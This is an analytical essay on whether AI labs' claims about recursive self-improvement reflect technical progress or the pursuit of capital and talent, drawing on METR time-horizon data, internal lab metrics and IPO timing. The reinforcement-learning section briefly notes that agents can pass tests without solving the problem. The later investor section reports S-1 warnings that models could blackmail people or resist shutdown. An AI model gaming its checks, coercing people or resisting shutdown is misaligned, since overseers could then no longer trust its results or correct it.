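### Training on checkable rewards

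A language model first learns to predict text that people have written. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely. A reward is checkable if a program can compute it, for instance by running tests on code or comparing an answer with the known solution.

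Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming problem and 4 of them pass the tests. In a common version of the method, each attempt gets a weight equal to its own score minus the average score. The average here is 0.25, so a pass has a weight of 0.75 and a failure has a weight of −0.25. Training then changes the model's parameters in the direction

Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where x is the problem, yᵢ is an attempt, rᵢ is its score, r̄ is the average score and π is the probability that the model assigns to the attempt. In other words, the model becomes more likely to do what it did in the 4 passes and less likely to do what it did in the 12 failures. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all 16 pass. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and as it improves, harder problems come into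 that range.

Because the reward depends only on the result, the model can find its own way to reach it. Working at length, checking and starting again often lead to more correct answers, so training strengthens these behaviors and produces a reasoning model.

Code suits the method unusually well. A computer can run a program and its tests in seconds, so nobody has to read each attempt. Public software projects supply ready-made problems, each with a bug report and tests that distinguish a working fix from a broken one. An agent also sees error messages while it works and can learn to respond to them.

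Anthropic reports that models' scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can repair real software, rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code, success rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months.

But this training teaches a model to satisfy the checker, which can miss much of what people want. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the SWE-bench fixes that had passed the tests. An agent can also cheat by passing the tests without solving the problem.

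Research is harder still to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, notes that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when someone chooses a new research direction. A researcher may wait months to learn whether a direction was any good, and then has only one result, so a model can't practise choosing directions 16 times in an afternoon.

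Still, some research can be scored. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't carry over to real training runs, so the fair comparison is between models, or between a model and a person, on the same code.

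Anthropic's project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one also had a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers the method closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. These impressive results support the insiders' argument for any research question that somebody has already turned into a number to maximise, a step that Anthropic's staff did themselves in this project.

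### Time horizons

The best-known evidence that agents can handle longer tasks comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, which one can write as

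P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them much sooner. METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. The horizon also depends heavily on the reliability required. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time, but could reach 80% reliability only on one-hour tasks.

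METR first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold each year. Data on models from 2024 and 2025 gave a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth each year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* suggested that companies had achieved this faster growth by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of their computing power.

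No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest measurements on 20 November, using some tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the earlier set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months and reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

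| Model | When | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The individual time horizon estimates are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long they would take people. By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times.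 The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes part of the early growth less impressive than it looks, and the later growth more impressive, because difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes and the time horizon kept growing at the same pace.

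The most damaging objection is that METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have clear success criteria, like the tasks developers use in training. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) said that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google.

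Naam's comparison has weaknesses. The benchmark figures were converted from an index of general ability rather than measured directly by METR, and some staff requests may have been impossible for anyone to fulfill. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which may have been further ahead. But these weaknesses would have to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. The claim that AI can do a week's work is best read as meaning that it has about an even chance of completing a well-specified task that would take someone new to the project a week.

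### Data from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when it launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The amount of code merged per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and reached 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. A programmer who solves a problem in 50 lines has usually done better than one who needs 400, and an agent that writes quickly may write a lot of code that nobody needs. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", though it says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines.

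Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done. The size of the gain depends on how important code is to research. For illustration, suppose that research output is proportional to Cˢ, where C is the amount of useful code and s, between 0 and 1, measures its importance. An eightfold increase in C would double output if s is one third, but raise it by only 23% if s is one tenth. If much of the extra code is of little use, C has grown less than eightfold.

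In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have considered the question carefully. But in a separate survey that Todd describes, only one of 18 Anthropic researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it.

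Anthropic's comparison of its models' next steps with its researchers' comes closest to testing judgment. The company took 129 detours from researchers' sessions between January and March 2026, showed a model only the work before each one, and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025. With only 129 detours, each score has a margin of error of about eight points. When researchers had made strong choices, Anthropic's models beat them only about 20% of the time.

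Even the higher score falls far short of showing that the model has better judgment than a researcher. Suppose that a share d of all decisions are detours, and that both the detours and the control set of 127 strong choices are typical. The model would then win 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d) of the time. It would match researchers, at 50%, only if they went astray in about 68% of their decisions. The control set is evidence against the suspicion that Claude simply prefers other Claudes' suggestions, because Claude usually sided with the human there.

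By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

Such figures measure effort, so an agent that runs all night without making progress adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery. Heavy use suggests that researchers find the agents worth running, but OpenAI's staff have unusually cheap access to them and a professional interest in trying them out. OpenAI also reported that staff were asking one another for technical help less often, and that one team had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. This evidence is modest, but it is harder to explain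 by enthusiasm alone than heavy use is.

OpenAI's data on success are more informative and less flattering. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates rose between January and July, but people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. OpenAI updated its figures in *The jagged frontier* on 18 November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the update showed that agents now completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). Agents' performance was therefore very uneven even in programming, a field well suited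 to training with checkable rewards.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

Altman's essay and Anthropic's survey both relied on people's estimates of how much AI helps them, and METR's best-known experiment gives a reason to distrust such estimates. In a 2025 trial, METR decided at random whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The early-2025 models made them 19% slower, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, but the developers greatly overestimated how much AI was helping them.

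METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, described new data suggesting that the slowdown had reversed and that later models made developers materially faster. It also said that the experiment had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to risk having to do that work without it. The remaining tasks were those on which AI helped least, so the data understated its benefit. Many developers had also begun running several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

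METR has since tried another design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on a task with a clear score, and because it compared two models, it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. But it did measure a gain from replacing one model with a newer one released the same year.

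The 2025 trial therefore shows that self-reports can be badly wrong, but not that AI is useless to researchers now. Someone using a 2026 agent may be several times faster and still overstate the gain. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, estimated that AI had multiplied labour productivity at Anthropic in spring 2026 by around 1.6, rather than the 4 its researchers reported.

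### Judgment and computing power as bottlenecks

Even a large gain on most of a job can leave the whole job not much faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k),

where p is the share of the original time that goes on the work being accelerated and k is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster. The remaining 20% takes as long as before and the accelerated part shrinks to 8%, so the total falls to 28% of the original time, and the whole becomes about 3.6 times faster. If AI did the 80% instantly, the speed-up would still be only 5 times.

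In the example, after the tenfold improvement, the part of the work that AI does not speed up takes 20 of every 28 hours, or 71% of the time. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks to take up more and more of its researchers' effort. Anthropic has already met one such bottleneck in code review. Its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so Claude now reads every proposed change as well.

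Anthropic gives two replies to the argument that the need for human judgment will limit the pace of AI research. First, even if AI never learns to set directions, people who spend nearly all their time setting them can steer far more work than before. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, whereas a researcher with cheap agents can take on projects that used to cost too much. Second, models may learn judgment the way they learned to explain why a joke is funny, which they used to do badly.

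As of November 2026, the evidence gives the second reply little support. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) saw a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The rapid gains have come mostly on tasks whose results can be checked, as one would expect from how developers train the models, though this does not prove that models will continue to lack judgment.

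Computing power also limits progress, because finding out whether an idea improves a large model requires training models with it. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because the supply of computing power would stay the same. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace. The two estimates agree quite well. If the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, Todd's figures imply an exponent of about 0.39, so a fourfold gain would make progress 1.7 times as fast.

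In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the supply of chips limits AI progress less than many economists had supposed. He was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a partly redacted audit which estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of about two. If AI labour had already doubled the pace of research, the supply of chips could not have been capping the speedup much below that. Davidson added that chips might still limit progress later, and that some improvements may appear only in very large training runs, which extra labour cannot replace.

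On this evidence, a well-informed insider could reasonably have thought it plausible that most research tasks would soon be automated. That an intelligence explosion would soon follow is a much bigger claim, because it requires the feedback to stay strong while judgment and computing power become scarcer.

### Do the dates fit?

Technical progress broadly came before the public statements, as would be expected if it caused them. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. In March, METR published its time horizon paper, which already suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024. Altman's essay followed in June.

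OpenAI's target dates fit the trend well. When the company announced them in October 2025, GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. If the horizon doubled every four months from August 2025, it would reach a 40-hour week around the end of 2026 and roughly 490 hours, or twelve working weeks, by March 2028. Those horizons are roughly what one would want from a research intern and an automated AI researcher, respectively, though the first would come a few months after OpenAI's target for the intern. On the older seven-month trend, the horizon would not reach a working week until early 2028. OpenAI has not said that it chose its dates this way, but someone who believed in the faster trend could have arrived at them honestly.

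When OpenAI made its forecast in October 2025, it had little experience of agents doing research, and most of its own researchers had hardly begun to work that way. Its median researcher was still using coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June, median use in the research department was 56 times its November 2025 level. By the time of Clark's forecast, Anthropic's essay and OpenAI's progress report in 2026, both companies had a good deal of internal evidence.

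The claims made in mid-2025 fit this explanation less well. Altman repeated scientists' reports that their productivity had doubled or tripled, at a time when the best available experiment, on programmers rather than scientists, was finding a slowdown. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 still did worse on Anthropic's speed test than a skilled researcher could with a few hours' work. Leaders see unreleased models, so Altman may have known of results that outsiders did not, but his essay didn't cite any. Zuckerberg gave no measurements for his "glimpses", which are too vague to match to any particular advance.

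Google DeepMind also fits this explanation poorly. It had strong reasoning models and coding agents, so if the technology alone had led companies to speak publicly, it should have been about as outspoken as OpenAI. Clark instead judged it the most circumspect of the three leading developers.

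## Competition for capital

Google DeepMind's reticence about RSI may have had more to do with funding than with technology. Google could pay for its laboratory's computing with profits from its other businesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep persuading outsiders to pay for theirs. If advertising RSI helps raise money, the companies that depend most on outside funding should do it most. Meta fits this explanation less well, because it was also very profitable and Zuckerberg advertised RSI anyway, though he did have shareholders to reassure about his spending on AI.

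### Why a stake in the leader could be worth so much

A developer six months ahead of a rival can normally sell a better product for six months, while the rival can close the gap by copying, hiring or spending. But if the leader automated its research, its lead would grow. Its AI researchers would improve its models faster, better models would attract more customers, and the revenue would buy computing power to run more AI researchers. The rival, still relying mostly on people, would fall further behind. Eventually the leader would sell the best model for almost every kind of paid work, and the rival would have little that anyone wanted to buy.

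If both companies follow the growth equation from earlier, dA/dt = kAʳ, with the same k and r, the rival reaches every level of capability exactly six months after the leader, whatever r is. The ratio between their capabilities shrinks towards one if r is less than 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and keeps growing if r is greater than 1. So a leader pulls away only if the feedback is strong enough for an intelligence explosion, or if it has some other advantage that its rival can't match, such as far more computing power.

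An investor doesn't need to be confident of any of this. The value of the company can be written as

V = pW + (1 − p)B,

where p is the chance that it becomes the runaway winner, W is its value if it does, and B is its value as an ordinary business. For illustration, let B be $300 billion, W be $20 trillion and p be 5%. Then V is about $1.3 trillion, and more than three quarters of that comes from an outcome that the investor thinks will probably not happen. Each extra percentage point of p adds $197 billion. A public statement that moved investors from 5% to 6% would add about three times as much value as Anthropic raised in its largest private funding round.

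The same calculation makes huge spending on computing look rational. If $100 billion of data centres raised p by one percentage point, the investment would be worthwhile even if ordinary customers never paid for the capacity.

Nobody can measure p or W, and small changes in either outweigh everything investors do know about the business. W also depends on the winner keeping its profits, although a government might tax them away or take control of the company. Rivals can also copy the leader's model. Anthropic has reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis by an AI vendor. Anthropic called these distillation attacks, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. A follower that can do this cheaply benefits from the leader's automated research without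 having any of its own.

### Anthropic's 2023 deck

Anthropic was already making part of this argument to investors by April 2023, when TechCrunch obtained one of its pitch decks. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day and require $1 billion of spending over 18 months.

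Anthropic wrote in the deck that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The predicted lead could last for at least two reasons. If each generation of models costs several times more than the one before, only companies that earned money from the last generation can afford the next. That would keep newcomers out, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from overtaking one another. RSI is a stronger reason, because it could prevent even a close rival from catching up. "Anyone" in the prediction could mean only newcomers or could include close rivals, and an investor could accept the narrower claim without believing in RSI.

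The deck shows that the financial motive existed in 2023, two years before the public statements changed, so it can't by itself explain the change. Anthropic's investors heard that spring about a lead that competitors couldn't overcome, while in September the company was describing autonomous AI research to the public as a reason for extra precautions. But the amounts at stake grew. In 2023 Anthropic hoped to raise $5 billion over two years, and in May 2026 it raised thirteen times that in one round.

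Anthropic's own rise is also a reason to doubt that leads last. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) gave the latest valuations as $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI, which had long been the larger company.

### The dates that critics cite

OpenAI announced its research targets on 28 October 2025, the day it completed its restructuring. The business became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit foundation controlled it and initially owned about 26% of it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, OpenAI said the new structure aligned its fundraising with a public-interest mandate. In the same presentation, Altman described plans for about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, costing about $1.4 trillion in total.

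OpenAI chose to present its research target and its computing plan together. The target gave the plan a purpose, because the automated researchers would run on hundreds of thousands of chips. Altman also wanted eventually to add a gigawatt of capacity every week, as revenue and confidence in the models grew. At the same cost per gigawatt, about $47 billion, that would come to $2.4 trillion a year. Such a plan is hard to justify by demand for a better chatbot, and much easier to justify if the computing power will do the work of scientists. The presentation therefore supports the competition explanation, but one would equally expect it from leaders who believed in the target and needed the computing power to reach it.

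Anthropic's timing looks more deliberate. On 28 May 2026, the company announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. On 1 June, it said it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. On 4 June, it published *When AI builds itself*. Nolan reported that some observers wondered whether the company was trying to stir up excitement before its stock market debut.

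Anthropic was also competing with OpenAI, which was preparing its own filing. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* argued that whichever company listed first would reach the widest pool of investors and set the benchmark for valuing the other. If investors think one company will take most of the market, they care more about whether a company is ahead than whether it is doing well. This gives each company a reason to answer any sign of progress from the other with one of its own.

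### How often a random date would look suspicious

Anthropic announced investments, pledges and the formal steps of its share sale so often that it was hard for the company to publish anything without appearing to be courting investors. These announcements begin with a funding round in March 2025.

| Date | Funding event | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Series E round | $3.5 billion at a $61.5 billion valuation |
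| 2 September 2025 | Series F round | $13 billion at $183 billion |
| 18 November 2025 | Pledges from Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to $15 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | Series G round | $30 billion at $380 billion, including part of the November pledges |
| 20 April 2026 | Investment from Amazon | $5 billion, and up to $20 billion later |
| 28 May 2026 | Series H round | $65 billion at $965 billion |
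| 1 June 2026 | Confidential draft S-1 | No price set |
| 26 October 2026 | Public S-1 | No price set |
| 10 November 2026 | Start of the roadshow, the sales tour for investors | $70 to $78 a share |
| 18 November 2026 | Final share price | $83 a share |
| 20 November 2026 | Close of the sale | $119.5 billion, including a private placement |

Of the 640 days from 1 March 2025 to 30 November 2026, 385 (60%) fall within 30 days before or after at least one event. An announcement on a randomly chosen day would therefore have a 60% chance of looking suspiciously timed. In 2026 alone, when Anthropic said the most about RSI, the share of such days is 69%. Leaving out the two filings and the start of the roadshow lowers the share for the full 21 months only to 56%.

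If a company courting investors always published within 30 days of a funding event, finding a statement in that window would multiply the odds that the company was courting investors by 1/0.60, or about 1.7. The evidence would be weaker if such a company sometimes published at other times.

The June essay came only three days after the filing, so it can be tested against a narrower window. Only 68 of the 640 days (11%) are within three days of a funding event. If a company courting investors would publish that close to an event half the time, the essay's timing raises the odds that the company was courting investors by a factor of nearly five, which is worth taking seriously. But critics picked out this date because it was so close to the filing. A company that made five statements about RSI on random days would have a 43% chance of making at least one within three days of a funding event.

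Timing also matters, because publicity can help sell shares only before buyers have committed their money. The essay appeared on 4 June, a week after Anthropic announced the $65 billion round, its largest private one, and 167 days before it set the price of its public shares. That date is not among the 34% of days that fall on a funding event or in the 30 days before one. Clark's forecast of 4 May does fall within such a period, as Anthropic announced the round 24 days later. But he published it in his own newsletter, and the investors' decisions are unlikely to have depended on it.

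US law restricts publicity that could stir up demand for shares before a company has publicly filed its S-1, which is why Anthropic's notice of 1 June disclosed little more than the existence of the draft. Publishing an essay on the power of its models three days later also carried some legal risk. A company that cared only about the share sale might have published it before the filing or waited.

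Anthropic may still have timed the essay deliberately. It may have wanted months of attention before the sale, and the essay could have shaped how investors thought of the company by November. But the dates alone are poor evidence of this, and an internal email about when to publish would be stronger evidence than all of them together.

### Start-ups with only the story to sell

Start-ups provide clearer evidence of whether RSI attracts investors, because they have little or no revenue that could attract them instead. *RSI Is the New AGI* reprints an observation that the technology analyst Michael Spencer made after Anthropic's essay, that "the latest batch of huge seed [funding] rounds" had gone to AI start-ups focused on RSI. A seed round is usually a company's first substantial outside investment, so these investors were paying for a plan and the people behind it. That is good evidence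 that RSI attracts investors, though well-known founders might have raised nearly as much for another ambitious project. It is weaker evidence about the large developers, because a start-up without customers has to raise money on its plans, while Anthropic already had customers.

### Would warnings put investors off?

An essay about losing control of AI is a strange thing to show prospective shareholders. The pause that Anthropic discussed would hold back its growth, and talk of danger can encourage governments to intervene, which can be costly. On 12 June 2026, eight days after the essay, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic disabled both for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, as AllMind recounts. Nothing suggests that the essay prompted the order, but shareholders reading about uncontrollable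 AI that month had a real example of how government intervention could hurt the business.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the risks it disclosed. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its models could blackmail people, resist being shut down or create "existential risks", according to a report in The Register that Tsai (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic S-1*. Anthropic made the S-1 public on 26 October and, on 10 November, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later, it set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The shares rose on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

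Fear of RSI may still have kept some investors away. Anthropic's IPO price range was well below the $2 trillion valuation that some people had suggested weeks before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). But AI shares in general were falling at the time, which is a simpler explanation for the lower range.

Investors also had reason to think the warnings would cost them little. Anthropic supported a pause only if its rivals joined. According to Nolan, the company had dropped its central pledge in February 2026 never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". A shareholder could read the essay, conclude that a pause was unlikely, and mainly take away that Claude was writing most of the company's code.

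The objection does show that the desire for capital does not explain the warnings themselves well. A company that wanted only money could have published the productivity figures and left out the warnings about loss of control, much as Zuckerberg gave risk only two sentences in his letter. Anthropic may have had another reason to warn and found that the warning did not hurt its fundraising.

### Did Anthropic need a story?

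By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's ordinary business was strong enough to attract investors. In February it reported annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion, and by May the figure was above $47 billion. Garfinkle described the demand to invest in the May round as "relentless" even before the essay appeared.

Anthropic made little use of RSI in announcing these rounds. Its February and May announcements cover business customers, coding products and computing capacity, and neither mentions automated AI research. The investors quoted in them talk mostly about how companies use Claude. At least one investor probably did have RSI in mind, however. Situational Awareness LP, a significant investor in the May round, is the fund of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who forecast in 2024 that automated AI research would lead to superintelligence.

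Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its valuation during the months when talk of RSI was spreading. When the company raised money in September 2025, its valuation was about 37 times its annualised revenue. The ratio fell to 27 in February 2026 and to about 20 in May. One might expect it to have risen if investors had been paying more and more for the chance of a runaway winner. A hidden premium is still possible, because such ratios tend to fall as a company grows, and 20 times revenue is a high price for most businesses. But it isn't extraordinary by the standards of 2026. AllMind calculated that SpaceX went public in June at 94.5 times its revenue for the previous year.

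At least one large investor reportedly based its valuation of Anthropic on a sales forecast. Telugu Times' *Claude AI* describes a January 2026 pitch deck in which Coatue, which co-led the February round, predicted that Anthropic would have $200 billion of revenue and be worth up to $2.4 trillion by 2031. The top valuation is 12 times revenue, which an investor could find plausible without believing in full RSI. Coatue's revenue estimate for 2026 was $18 billion, which Anthropic nearly matched in the third quarter alone.

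Several of Anthropic's backers had an even more ordinary reason to invest, since they sold it computing power. Such suppliers can profit from the race for computing power whether or not anybody wins it. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft and Nvidia would invest up to $15 billion and that it would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic took $5 billion from Amazon in April and committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares when Anthropic went public.

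Even developers with strong revenue need to justify future spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 12 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and judged that it would need more. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had taken in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, but it could pay for those commitments only if it kept growing quickly for years. Growth had already begun to slow. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, quarterly revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. On Mowshowitz's reading, the S-1 made RSI central to the business plan, at a time when investors had the most reason to ask where later growth would come from.

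The argument from revenue is also a much better defense of Anthropic than of OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI was proposing to spend $1.4 trillion, and by June 2026 Garfinkle was citing reports that its finances were weaker than Anthropic's and its shares less sought after. OpenAI therefore had much more to gain than Anthropic from promising an automated AI researcher by a set date.

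## Competition for researchers

Developers compete for researchers as well as capital, and a claim that impresses investors may not convince researchers for long. Investors can back both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they see mostly what each company chooses to disclose. A researcher has to pick one employer, but usually understands the technology and can see soon after arriving how much of the research AI agents do. If the company exaggerated, the new employee can leave and warn others. Word would spread fast because the field is small. Fortune (2025) cited estimates that only about 2,000 people in the world can advance the most capable models.

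Researchers should therefore see through empty claims about RSI sooner than investors. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their stock vests, or becomes theirs outright, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This gives new hires half a year to observe the company from the inside before they own any shares. After that, they have less incentive to speak up, because employees who own shares may lose money by telling the public that the company's claims are inflated.

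Many researchers also want to work on RSI for its own sake, and some would accept lower pay to do so. If Meta offers $10 million a year and OpenAI offers $6 million, a researcher who would give up more than $4 million a year to work on OpenAI's project will choose OpenAI. Researchers can't prefer a project they haven't heard of, so even a sincere company has a reason to advertise it.

### Meta's hiring campaign

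Pay for AI researchers rose sharply in mid-2025. After Meta's Llama 4 model disappointed people, Mark Zuckerberg set out to hire a new team. In June, Meta hired four OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao (Gurman and Wagner, 2025, *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*). Within days, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, whose company, Scale AI, had just received about $14 billion from Meta.

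Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), citing WIRED, put the largest pay packages at up to $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) put the median pay of Meta's research scientists at about $400,000, which makes the largest packages nearly 190 times the median. Lutz also cited a Bloomberg report that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large models, would get more than $200 million over several years.

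The sums are disputed. Altman spoke of $100 million signing bonuses, but Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that this was some new hires' total compensation, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meta had a $10 billion budget for talent and had pursued half of his direct reports. If Chen was right about the budget, it came to $5 million per person in the estimated pool of 2,000.

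Large offers didn't persuade every researcher. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta offer worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, according to Entrepreneur, though he joined Meta that October. Axios quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's "laggard history in generative AI has made some recruits hesitant".

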